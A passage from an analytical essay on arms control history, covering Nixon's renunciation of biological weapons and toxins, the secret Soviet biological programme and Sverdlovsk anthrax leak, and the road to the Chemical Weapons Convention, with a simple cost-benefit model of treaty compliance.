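Vannoy also argued, more convincingly, that if the superpowers agreed to strict limits on nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological arsenal with nothing to match it. Biological weapons were redundant only as long as the nuclear weapons remained, so a disarmament treaty could make them useful again. The objection carried little weight in 1969, when no such treaty was close, but it shows that redundancy can be temporary.

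Mauroni rejects the nuclear explanation as "popular but insufficient". As he sees it, officials had to decide whether they would automatically turn to nuclear weapons after a biological attack if they couldn't reply in kind. A president might well hesitate to do that, for example after an attack on troops abroad that killed few people, and the threat would be a weak deterrent if the president probably wouldn't carry it out.

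But the United States' whole arsenal, not just its nuclear weapons, made biological weapons redundant. DuBridge told the council that he would rather reply with chemical weapons than nuclear ones, and Kissinger had summarised the case against biological weapons by saying that the country did not need them given its "nuclear and other weapons". Chemical and conventional forces filled much of the gap that worries Mauroni.

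The decision on chemical weapons is a useful comparison because the same people made it at the same time, with the same nuclear arsenal. Kissinger's paper for Nixon reported the view that tactical nuclear weapons made lethal chemical weapons unnecessary too. Some officials feared that a chemical arsenal might encourage a chemical attack, since the enemy would expect a milder response. Kissinger still recommended keeping chemical weapons, and Nixon agreed.

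Nuclear weapons alone do not explain Nixon's decision, because they should have made chemical weapons redundant too, and he kept those. Redundancy explains the decision much better when combined with the particular weakness of biological weapons in retaliation. Chemical weapons, unlike biological ones, worked quickly enough for a commander to retaliate with them, and they would force enemy troops into the same masks and heavy clothing as the Americans. Officials also believed that the Soviet Union had large chemical stocks, while they knew little about its biological ones.

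### Denying poorer states a cheap equaliser

People have called chemical and biological weapons the "poor man's atomic bomb" because they could matter much more to a country without nuclear weapons than to a superpower. If the United States had perfected biological weapons, it would have shown poorer states that they worked and helped to make them respectable. It could hope to protect its advantage in weapons that few others could afford by renouncing biological ones. Renouncing them would lower *H* in the inequality over time, even without a treaty.

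Officials certainly understood the first half of this argument. The council's staff described biological weapons as relatively inexpensive and thought almost any industrial nation could produce them. When Kissinger asked in October whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, everyone agreed that they could. Officials could therefore believe that the United States didn't need biological weapons, even though they would be dangerous in the hands of other countries.

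There is much less evidence that Nixon gave up biological weapons to discourage poorer states from acquiring them as a cheap equaliser. Nobody followed up Kissinger's question in the meeting, and discouraging poorer states isn't among the November report's arguments for and against a lethal biological capability. Nixon did speak publicly of "the examples we set today", but a president would probably say that about any act of disarmament. The clearest statement of the motive came later, in the debate over toxins, when Elliot Richardson of the State Department and Gerard Smith, who headed the arms control agency, warned that American interest in toxins might stimulate interest elsewhere. The motive may have contributed to Nixon's decision, but the record doesn't show that it was decisive.

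### Protecting the chemical programme

The evidence for a political motive is much better. Laird told the November meeting that the government was "falling into a bad trap" by treating chemical and biological weapons together, because people who opposed one also opposed the other. He thought the United States was about to lose its chemical capability, which he considered necessary for deterrence. Giving up biological weapons would separate the two and make chemical weapons easier to defend politically. The night before the meeting, he had told Kissinger that nobody could support biological warfare, though people could support biological research.

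Nixon adopted Laird's strategy, including its vocabulary. The first instruction in the National Security Council's decision memorandum replaced the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" with "The Chemical Warfare Program" and "The Biological Research Program". Two weeks later Laird wrote to complain that officials were still using the old term.

Public relations came up throughout the meeting. Nixon wanted a "positive public statement" that would show leadership without neglecting national security. He suggested moving some of the research to the health department, which "relaxes the scientists". Congress was also pressing the government, and a law passed that November required regular reports on both programmes and restricted the transport and open-air testing of lethal agents.

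Many governments also believed that the Geneva Protocol prohibited the American use of tear gas in Vietnam. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, had warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in difficulty if Washington didn't settle its position. Nixon decided to submit the Protocol to the Senate at last, but with a statement that it didn't cover tear gas or herbicides. Renouncing biological weapons let him offer his critics a real concession while continuing the practices they objected to in Vietnam.

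Mauroni considered the reasons for the review "largely political, not pragmatic". That fits the timing and helps explain why Nixon made an announcement at all. Kissinger had remarked in October that the biological programme's low priority was already "a form of tacit arms control". The government could have let the programme shrink quietly, but it would have received no credit for that.

Politics explains less well why Nixon chose to give up biological weapons in particular. Critics were complaining about nerve gas accidents, tear gas and herbicides, but he kept all three kinds of chemical. He gave up the weapons his advisers thought they could most easily do without. As a political strategy, this didn't work very well. According to Mauroni, Congress and others kept treating chemical and biological weapons as one subject, and modernisation of the chemical arsenal suffered.

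### The toxin decision of February 1970

Nixon's announcement left it unclear whether he had also given up toxins. Toxins come from living organisms but don't reproduce or spread from person to person, so they act more like chemical weapons. On 31 December 1969 Kissinger ordered another study in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*. Michael Guhin, a member of his staff, had advised him that "the real issue" was how useful toxins would be as chemical weapons and whether stockpiling them would improve national security. If the government had followed that advice, its decision would have directly tested the usefulness explanation.

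The military saw more promise in toxins than in the biological weapons it had just given up. At a meeting on 29 January 1970, Vannoy said that a small amount of toxin could cover a larger area than other chemical agents. Researchers had paid little attention to toxins, and he did not want to rule out weapons that "may prove to be the best thing we have".

McRae was less impressed, calling the only lethal toxin then available a poor military weapon because immunisation and masks protected well against it. He thought a commander would do better to retaliate with nerve agents that act through the skin. Existing stocks were tiny, at less than 15 pounds of lethal toxins and 100 pounds of incapacitating ones.

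The study offered three options. The United States could keep the right to all toxins, renounce those made by biological processes but keep the right to those made by chemical synthesis, or renounce both. The second option would have meant waiting at least three to five years, because nobody could yet make a militarily useful toxin by chemical synthesis.

| Office or official | Biological weapons, November 1969 | Toxins, early 1970 |
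|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs | Keep stocks and production; then accept defensive research | Keep the right to all |
| Defense Department | Defensive research only | Keep the right to synthetic toxins |
| Science adviser (DuBridge) | Defensive research only | Keep the right to synthetic toxins |
| Kissinger | Defensive research only | Keep the right to synthetic toxins |
| State Department and arms control agency | Defensive research only | Renounce all |
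| Information Agency | Defensive research only | Renounce all |
| Nixon | Defensive research only | Renounced all |

Kissinger wasn't convinced that toxins would be useful, but he didn't want to abandon a new field before anyone knew what it could produce. By February he also worried that a further concession would endanger the chemical weapons programme, which the November concession had seemed likely to protect. If the United States gave up one weapon made by chemical means, critics would ask why it didn't give up the rest.

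Those who wanted to renounce all toxins appealed mainly to the promise Nixon had already made. McRae pointed out that a factory making toxins by biological processes could also make biological weapons, so keeping such factories would cast doubt on the November decision. Allowing only synthetic toxins would leave an apparent loophole, because they were identical to biologically produced ones and other countries could falsely claim to be synthesizing theirs. Frank Shakespeare, head of the Information Agency, thought complete renunciation would be the clearest way to follow up the announcement. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* also lists a paper called "What Policy for Toxins?" that circulated privately that January.

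Nixon's initials are on Kissinger's draft orders for keeping the synthetic option, but someone wrote "Option III" above them. The White House announced a complete renunciation on 14 February, and National Security Decision Memorandum 44 put it into effect six days later. The memorandum doesn't give Nixon's reasons.

Nixon gave up toxins while their usefulness was still unknown, against the advice of the Joint Chiefs and Kissinger. This is hard to explain by military usefulness alone, since a government concerned only with usefulness would have found out how useful toxins were before deciding. The arguments for renouncing them were mostly about keeping the first renunciation credible and winning support at home and abroad. Whether a government keeps a weapon can evidently depend on the weapon's resemblance to something it has already renounced, as well as on what the weapon can do.

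But the toxin decision doesn't refute the weaker claim that states give up only what they can spare. The United States was producing no toxin weapons and still had nerve agents for the same tasks, so Nixon gave up only a distant possibility. He might have decided differently if the chiefs had already had a toxin that outperformed nerve gas.

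## Why did the Soviet Union sign the biological ban and then break it?

Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, and then supported a British proposal for one. The Soviet Union signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 while secretly expanding what became the world's largest biological weapons programme. If states ban only weapons they can do without, we need to explain why the Soviet Union signed a ban on weapons it was still developing.

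### Separating germs from gas

Diplomats had treated chemical and biological weapons as one subject since the Geneva Protocol. UNODA recounts that Britain suggested in a working paper that they deal with biological weapons separately and first. Britain presented a draft treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva on 10 July 1969. It had already ended its own biological programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), so it would give up very little under the ban.

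The United States agreed that biological weapons would be easier to ban than chemical weapons. Armies had used chemical weapons in modern wars, and many states kept them to deter a chemical attack. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* explains that those states would want reliable proof that others were disarming too. In effect, Britain and the United States proposed to start with the weapon that fewer governments thought they needed.

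The Soviet Union and its allies responded on 19 September 1969 with a draft that banned both chemical and biological weapons. Their representative pointed out that the Geneva Protocol and United Nations resolutions had treated the two together, and warned that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. Many non-aligned governments also preferred a single treaty. The worry was reasonable, since governments took more than twenty years to agree on a chemical ban.

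On 30 March 1971 Moscow reversed its position and presented its own draft covering only biological weapons and toxins. Kissinger's aide Guhin reported that day, in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, that the Soviet Union apparently expected the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol soon. The Soviet ambassador had hinted at trading the change in position for ratification. According to CBW Events, newspapers noted that a Communist Party congress with disarmament on its agenda opened in Moscow the same day. Both explanations concern diplomacy and don't show what Soviet generals thought of the weapons.

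### A treaty without inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971. Leitenberg writes that they had removed Britain's proposed ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. In November, Joseph Godber, a British minister, instead told Parliament that they had removed an express ban on use and a procedure for taking complaints of use to the UN Secretary-General (Hansard 1971). By either account, the final treaty was weaker than Britain's proposal. Members could complain only to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

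Britain tried hard to restore the ban on use. Its ambassador, Henry Hainworth, argued that members with reservations to the Geneva Protocol would keep a legal right to retaliate with weapons the new treaty forbade them to make. Other members might become suspicious of innocent laboratories. CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology* shows that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff also regretted the omission of this ban. Two years earlier they had wanted to keep biological weapons, but now that the United States was destroying its own, they had good reason to want rivals bound as tightly as possible.

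The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 16 December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with France abstaining. The French delegate had complained that it prohibited weapons "the use of which is unlikely in any case" and set a precedent for disarmament without control. Members would have to rely on their own intelligence services, which favoured the states with the best ones. France outlawed biological weapons at home in June 1972 anyway, so it was probably more worried about the precedent than about losing the weapons. China, which had taken no part in the talks, called the treaty a "sham" and criticised it for leaving out chemical weapons. France joined in September 1984 and China two months later, although the treaty still had no inspections.

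The United States had already given up its biological weapons regardless of what the Soviet Union did, so it could accept a treaty without inspections. France asked what would happen if governments later agreed to treaties without inspections for weapons that mattered more.

### The programme behind the signature

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the Soviet programme to a secret decree in 1928, decades before the treaty. By the late 1960s the programme was making little progress, and Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who worked in it, said that the military command had considered closing it. Most of the highest defence officials had come to believe, much as Nixon's advisers had, that nuclear weapons far surpassed chemical and biological ones.

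The leadership decided to expand the programme instead. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, and Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Alibek (1999) gave a different order of events in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, describing a debate that took place after the Soviet Union joined the treaty and ended with officials intensifying the work. He was then at the start of his career and probably didn't witness the debate, though he later became deputy head of the programme's civilian branch.

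That branch, Biopreparat, presented itself as an ordinary biotechnology organisation. By Leitenberg's count, it ran 40 to 50 research, development and production sites together with the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. At least seven or eight of the plants were meant to begin mass production if war with the United States seemed near. Alibek estimated that more than 60,000 people worked on the programme to some degree in the late 1980s. He was responsible for about 32,000 of them. The programme violated the treaty from 26 March 1975, when the treaty took effect.

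### How investigators explained the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a city that foreigners could rarely visit. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. After an émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed the first reports that October, American analysts went back to satellite images from the spring and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that the analysts concluded an accident there had released anthrax into the air.

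The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had talked to Kissinger in 1969, to examine the evidence. He was sceptical because most of the reports were second-hand and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people, which fitted the story about meat. As late as 1989, Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

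Meselson finally took a team to the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and again in August 1993. Autopsy slides showed the damage that inhaled anthrax causes. The team also compared the victims' locations with wind records and found that nearly all had been in a narrow strip running southeast from Compound 19. Older research had shown that people can fall ill weeks after inhaling the spores, which explained why the deaths had continued for so long. Meselson published the findings in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

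Even this didn't prove that the site was making weapons. Meselson estimated that at most a gram had escaped, which left open the possibility of lawful defensive research. American weapons specialists thought pounds must have escaped, and Alibek said the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Scientists took years to prove an airborne leak, and they still needed insiders to tell them what the site was for.

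### Admission and denial

Western governments already had better evidence from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the main institutes and fled to Britain in October 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published Kremlin papers showing how officials reacted. The Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information about Sverdlovsk with the Americans, but backed down when the defence minister objected that this would contradict earlier Soviet denials. The British and American ambassadors protested formally on 14 May 1990. The next day, a senior official sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a selective account of the programme. Leitenberg reports that Western leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times by July 1991 without getting the programme closed.

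Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. He told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty and that a military accident had caused the deaths, and he said so publicly in May. Yeltsin banned the programme by decree but kept the officials who had run it in their posts. In September Russia promised to open its military biological sites to American and British visitors, but talks on the visits ended in 1996 without result. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials again claimed that all the Soviet work had been defensive. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

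### Why Moscow expanded the programme

The Soviet papers from the time of the decision remain secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* lists the programme's purpose and intended targets among the unanswered questions. Most of the available testimony comes from Biopreparat scientists, who weren't cleared to see military plans. The Central Committee papers that researchers have obtained start only in 1986.

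Soviet planners may have seen a use for biological weapons that American officials did not. According to Alibek, Soviet doctrine reserved them for massive attacks on targets far behind the battlefield. Many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed believed that China was the target, because of its huge population. (Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969.) Zilinskas also suggests that the weapons could have hindered America's recovery after a nuclear war. One of the main American objections to biological weapons was that they take days or weeks to work, but this delay would matter less in a long war or after a nuclear exchange.

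The treaty may even have made the weapons more valuable to Moscow, because an enemy who thought they were gone would be less prepared for them. But as long as the weapons were secret, they could not deter an attack.

There are good reasons to doubt that the programme had a clear military plan. Leitenberg found that its delivery systems couldn't reach the continental United States, though they could reach Europe and China. American researchers interviewed former Soviet planners at length in the early 1990s, and the word "biological" doesn't appear in the two volumes of results. Zilinskas attributes this to extreme secrecy. That is plausible, but if most senior planners didn't know about the weapons, they can't have relied on them much.

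Soviet leaders may instead have believed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the programme that the United States was still developing biological weapons. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had encouraged this suspicion. Until mid-1971, the FBI and the army used a double agent to send Moscow false reports that a secret American programme was continuing. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever in deceiving the Soviets.

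Researchers disagree about how much the deception mattered. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that it "may have led to" the huge expansion of the anthrax programme. Two years later Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception hadn't affected the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers never mention the deception, but they start fifteen years too late to settle the question. Distrust could explain why the expansion began, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the expansion continued for two decades, during which Soviet intelligence never located an American programme.

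The evidence is strongest for the influence of particular people and institutions. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 that national defence required the new biotechnology. Former colleagues remembered him saying that nobody would pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the scientists interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the programme's most influential advocate.

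Ovchinnikov's ally, General Yefim Smirnov, ran the military side of the programme and had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons were enough. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked military questions and left most of them to the defence ministry. Thousands of jobs came to depend on the programme, and officials protected it even from Gorbachev and Yeltsin.

This testimony is biased, because civilian scientists knew more about scientific politics than about war plans. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov also needed a military argument to win over the generals. The most likely explanation is that institutions revived a weapon that much of the military thought it could do without, and used fear of American science to justify it. If so, a government can keep a weapon of doubtful *added value* because its makers are influential, which the usefulness explanation does not account for.

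### Accepting a ban and obeying it

The earlier inequality assumed that a state that signs a treaty also obeys it. Suppose instead that a state signs and secretly keeps its weapons. It still has their added value, *B*, and it still faces the risk *pL* from rivals who cheat. It also runs a chance *q* of exposure, which would cost it *C*. Its position is worth *B* − *pL* − *qC*, while refusing the treaty is worth *B* − *H*. Signing is therefore better when

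**H > pL + qC**

A state that intends to cheat keeps the weapon whether or not it signs, so the weapon's usefulness, *B*, does not affect its decision to sign. The signature shows only that the state would like its rivals to disarm, as most states would.

For the state without nuclear weapons in the earlier table (*B* = 4, *H* = 8, *p* = 0.3, *L* = 15), refusing the ban is worth −4 and obeying it −4.5, so an honest government should refuse. If cheating carries a 10% chance of exposure (*q*) and a penalty of 10 if exposed (*C*), signing and cheating is worth −1.5, which is better than either. Obeying is better than cheating only if *qC* is greater than *B*. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show why a treaty without inspections can attract governments that have no intention of keeping it. Dowty (2001), in *Making "No First Use" Work*, thought the Soviet violation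 was not very surprising, given Cold War hostility and the lack of inspections.

The Soviet Union didn't give up its biological weapons, so its case is consistent with the claim that states give up only weapons they can spare. But it makes the Biological Weapons Convention weaker evidence for that claim, because signing the treaty didn't show that a government considered the weapons useless. Destroying them is stronger evidence. The United States began destroying its stocks in July 1971, before the treaty was finished, and let reporters watch.

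### Attempts to add verification

In September 1991 members asked a group of experts to study possible verification measures, and in 1994 they set up another group to draft a binding agreement. The United States rejected the resulting draft in July 2001. It argued that inspections wouldn't catch a determined cheat but could expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories.

The Soviet case gives that argument some support. Alibek pointed out that the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and said that Soviet officials covered up what they could when American and British experts visited in 1991. But according to Hoffman, the experts left more suspicious than when they arrived. Inspections that can't prove a violation may still raise *q*, the chance of exposure, and make cheating less attractive.

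Members returned to the subject in December 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's report is due in December 2026. It decides by consensus, so a single member can block an agreement. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty using an AI verification system.

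## Why did the great powers accept a total ban on chemical weapons?

Nixon kept chemical weapons in 1969 because his advisers thought these weapons could do things that biological weapons couldn't. In January 1993 the United States and Russia, which owned most of the world's chemical weapons, signed a treaty that required them to destroy them all. Royse's rule can explain this only if chemical weapons had become much less useful by then, or had always been less useful than governments thought.

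### Gas against high explosive

The historian Bret Devereaux argues in a 2020 blog essay (ACOUP's *Collections*) that leading armies stopped using gas after the First World War because it didn't work well enough. He judges a chemical weapon by its added value over whatever the army would otherwise have fired.

According to Vogel (1997), a study for the US Army War College, armies used 124,200 tons of gas in the First World War, causing about 1.3 million casualties. About 91,000 of them died. Roughly nine million soldiers died in the war, so gas caused about one death in a hundred. Explosive shells caused many times more.

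Devereaux concludes that a ton of high explosive did more than a ton of gas. Gas caused about ten casualties a ton, but we can't say whether explosive did better without knowing how much of it the armies fired. Most gas casualties survived, but soldiers in hospital still couldn't fight. It is clearer that gas failed to do what commanders most wanted it to do, which was to break through lines of trenches. Tanks and new infantry tactics eventually did that.

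Devereaux, drawing on the biologist Matthew Meselson, argues that it is far easier to protect people from gas than from an equal weight of explosive. No clothing will stop a one-ton bomb, but a modern mask and protective suit together cost less than a soldier's rifle, so a rich army can make most of an enemy's chemical arsenal useless for a few hundred dollars per soldier.

Gas is also poorly suited to modern tactics. Devereaux relies here on Stephen Biddle's book *Military Power* (2004), which describes a "modern system" of fighting that armies developed during and after the First World War. Artillery had become so powerful that troops couldn't survive for long in any position the enemy could see. Armies learned to hide and spread out, and to attack by pinning defenders down with fire while other units moved around them. If the attackers moved fast enough, the defending commanders couldn't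 react in time and the defence collapsed. Fighting this way requires expensive vehicles and radios, and junior officers who can make decisions without waiting for orders.

Gas that lingers makes ground harder to cross for both sides, which is a problem for an army that wants to move quickly. Gases that disperse quickly avoid this problem, but they are expensive and difficult to store, and they do little to a well-equipped enemy in sealed vehicles.

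Devereaux calls armies that can't fight this way "static". They lack the equipment or the training, or their rulers don't trust junior officers to act independently. Gas can work against a static army, whose soldiers may have no masks, but a modern army can beat a static army without gas. In the 1991 Gulf War, by the figures Devereaux uses, the American-led coalition had 292 soldiers killed in action and Iraq had more than 25,000. If he is right, gas doesn't help a leading army against any opponent, because strong opponents have protection and weak ones would lose anyway.

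A chemical attack can help an attacker without killing anyone, by forcing the enemy to fight in masks and bulky suits. The attacker loses this advantage if its own troops have to wear them too. National Security Council staff pointed out in 1969 that the attackers might need protection from their own gas. An enemy with chemical weapons could also retaliate and force them into the same gear. The United States kept its chemical weapons mainly to threaten such retaliation.

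### Why the weapons survived 1969

The United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents in 1969. The Defense Department recommended destroying the 13,000 tons that were mustard gas, a First World War weapon, but wanted to keep the ability to retaliate.

Most of the argument concerned Europe, where officials agreed that the Soviet Union was better prepared for chemical war. If Soviet troops used gas, NATO would have to choose between fighting on in masks and using nuclear weapons. Supporters of the chemical arsenal said it offered a "middle option", a war fought with conventional and chemical weapons but not nuclear ones. The council's staff noted that the supporters hadn't shown that such a war was likely to stay non-nuclear, or how chemical weapons would help if it didn't.

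The existing stocks didn't fit the plan very well either. The United States kept enough chemical weapons in West Germany for about five days of large-scale use, and sending more from home would take about two weeks. European allies were unlikely to support a larger stockpile. The staff thought the government was doing enough to attract criticism but too little to retaliate effectively.

Nixon had kept lethal chemical weapons only to deter a chemical attack or retaliate for one, so *B* in the earlier inequality was zero for these weapons. The reason to keep them was *pL*, the risk from a rival's secret stockpile. Because the rival was the Soviet Union, both the chance of cheating (*p*) and the possible loss (*L*) looked large.

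Officials looked for a treaty that would avoid this risk. In 1972 Defense Secretary Laird proposed banning the production and transfer of lethal chemical weapons but leaving existing stockpiles alone. According to summaries from the Office of the Historian, the State Department and the arms control agency supported the idea, and the Joint Chiefs saw no harm in a similar treaty. The president's science adviser, Edward David, opposed any ban on production, and Kissinger wanted to know how anyone would monitor one. The proposal formally applied the same rule to everyone, but it would have worked like a two-tier treaty, because states with stockpiles could have kept them and other states could never have built any.

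In the 1980s the United States began to replace its chemical weapons. The Defense Department had recommended in 1969 that the country make no more until it had developed "binary" weapons, which are safer to store because they keep two less dangerous components apart until use. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Rebarber, 1994), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Reagan administration started producing a new generation of chemical munitions in the mid-1980s because it was worried about the large Soviet programme. In 1985 Congress passed a law ordering the Pentagon to destroy the old stockpile (Los Angeles Times, *Cohen, Albright Lobby for Chemical Arms Pact*, 1997).

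The United States was paying for new chemical weapons to replace ones it could have scrapped, so it evidently still thought it needed a way to respond to Soviet gas with gas. This is hard to reconcile with Devereaux's view that Nixon's policy of no first use had decisively settled American doubts about chemical weapons in 1969. He may be right, though, that both superpowers spent the Cold War looking for a use for a weapon they already had.

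### What had changed by 1991

When the Cold War ended, the United States no longer faced the war for which it had kept its chemical weapons. On 1 June 1990 President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to reduce their countries' stocks to 5,000 tons each. The agreement never took effect, because the two sides didn't settle the inspection rules and the Soviet Union was breaking up. Both governments also knew that the disarmament conference in Geneva was making progress on a complete ban.

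By then the best evidence that gas could still be useful came from Iraq's war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. After trying and failing to fight a war of movement, Iraq used gas to stop massed attacks by Iranian infantry, and later to clear the way for its own attacks. Devereaux stresses that the Iranians were badly prepared, with some units reportedly short of rifles. Gas was valuable to Iraq because its army couldn't manoeuvre well and its opponents had little protection.

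Other governments did very little about Iraq's use of gas. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, told a Senate hearing on 8 April 1997 that Western powers had ignored it because they saw Iraq as protection against Iran. After Iraq also gassed its own Kurdish population, governments held a conference in Paris in January 1989. They debated for five days and produced a final document that didn't mention Iraq, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996). Schlesinger thought this failure to enforce the Geneva Protocol had revived the talks on banning the weapons themselves. He doubted the logic, because the use of gas is much easier to detect than its manufacture.

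Iraq had also bought some of the ingredients for its chemical weapons from Western suppliers. Rebarber mentions a sale by an American company's Belgian subsidiary and reported sales from Britain, although Belgium and Britain both belonged to the Australia Group, whose members had agreed to control such exports. If Iraq could build a large chemical arsenal this way, other regional powers could too. The harm expected from rivals' weapons, *H* in the inequality, was therefore rising in places where American troops might have to fight.

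General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition against Iraq in early 1991, told senators in *Statement of General H. Norman Schwarzkopf, U.S. Army, Retired* that chemical and biological warfare was the one area in which Iraq far exceeded American capabilities. Iraq didn't use its chemical weapons in that war, and fear of nuclear retaliation is only one possible reason. A speaker in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Anthology and Annotated Bibliography* mentioned another guess, that the weapons had decayed and Iraq couldn't replace them after the coalition bombed its factories.

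American commanders concluded that they could deter gas attacks without having gas weapons themselves. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs until 1989, wrote in *A Pact Critical to the Nation's Security* that the military's first question about any arms agreement is "What do we give up?" and that in this case the answer was nothing.

The Gulf War was an imperfect test of that conclusion, because the United States still had chemical weapons and hadn't yet promised not to retaliate with them, which may have influenced Iraq's leaders. But the war showed that the coalition could defeat a large, chemically armed opponent in a few weeks without using any chemical weapons itself. A rival that secretly kept chemical weapons could still hurt American troops, but probably couldn't defeat them. So *L*, the loss from undetected cheating, now looked much smaller than it had when the enemy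 was the Soviet army in Germany.

### Bush's decision

On 13 May 1991, about ten weeks after the Gulf War, Bush announced in his *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (Bush, 1991) that the United States was "formally forswearing the use of chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation". The promise would take effect when the treaty then under negotiation did. He also committed the country unconditionally to destroying its entire stockpile within ten years of the treaty taking effect. The Pentagon dropped its plans for a new generation of chemical weapons the same year.

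Unlike Nixon, Bush waited for a treaty, but he didn't insist that every country with chemical weapons join it. Rebarber called this a unilateral concession, because the United States would disarm even if others kept their arsenals.

Bush's statement was mostly about other states. He said the war had shown that "unscrupulous regimes" would threaten innocent people with chemical weapons for as long as the world let the weapons exist. He proposed that members of the treaty refuse to trade in weapons-related materials with countries outside it, and that the negotiators in Geneva set a target date and stay in continuous session if necessary. The United States seems to have been giving up a weapon it could spare in order to make it harder for weaker states to get one, a motive that was hard to find in the records of Nixon's decision.

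The United States also dropped its demand for inspectors to have access to any suspected site at any time, and accepted a British alternative called "managed access". This lets the host of a challenge inspection cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off computers and limit which inspectors enter which areas. General John Shalikashvili, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1993, told senators that some of the treaty's imperfections were intentional, to protect American military secrets (quoted in Pell 1996, *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention*). The United States accepted a somewhat higher chance of missing a violation in return for more secrecy. Taking that risk would have been reckless if a hidden foreign stockpile had threatened it with defeat.

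The conference in Geneva adopted the text on 3 September 1992, and 130 countries signed it in Paris the following January.

### The argument in the Senate

The United States couldn't join the treaty until two-thirds of the Senate agreed, which took more than four years. A vote planned for September 1996 fell through after Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, objected to it. Claiborne Pell, a Democratic senator who supported the treaty, expected two amendments that would have kept the country out almost indefinitely. One required the director of central intelligence to certify "high confidence" in detecting violations, which Pell said no director could ever do. The other required Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria to ratify first.

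Rebarber, who opposed the convention, proposed starting again with a treaty modelled on the NPT that would let the United States keep a chemical stockpile to deter countries such as Russia, Iraq and North Korea. Spring (1996), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, another Heritage Foundation paper, complained that the equal ban treated American troops as if they were no more likely to face gas than the small police force of Costa Rica. Because American forces fought all over the world, Spring thought the United States deserved a special status like the one it had under the NPT. Spring also believed that Allied threats to retaliate in kind had deterred the use of gas in the Second World War, and that without chemical weapons the United States would have to depend more on nuclear threats.

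These proposals show that someone had thought of a two-tier chemical treaty. It would have suited a great power that valued its chemical weapons, but Bush and Clinton both preferred an equal ban. They may have doubted that other countries would accept a second treaty with a privileged group. Even so, the United States gave up its chemical weapons without seriously trying to retain a special right to them.

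Three former defense secretaries, Schlesinger, Donald Rumsfeld and Caspar Weinberger, came to the April 1997 hearing to oppose the treaty. A fourth, Dick Cheney, opposed it by letter. He had been in office when Bush made the decision and wrote that a ban had worried him even then, because chemical weapons were too easy to make and hide. The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, counted more than fifty generals, admirals and former senior officials who opposed the treaty. The opponents mostly argued that the worst governments would stay out or cheat, that Americans would feel safer than they were, and that the treaty could oblige members to share chemical technology with countries like Iran.

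Active and retired American commanders supported the treaty. Shalikashvili (1997), in *DoD News Briefing*, said that "we do not need chemical weapons to provide an effective deterrent". He thought good defences and the ability to respond overwhelmingly were enough, and he declined to rule out any means of responding. Since Congress had already ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons, he thought the country should make others destroy theirs too. The Los Angeles Times reported that American strategists said they would never use chemical weapons because they had "better cards", not for moral reasons. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, said that month that Powell, Schwarzkopf and more than a dozen other retired officers had signed a letter in favour.

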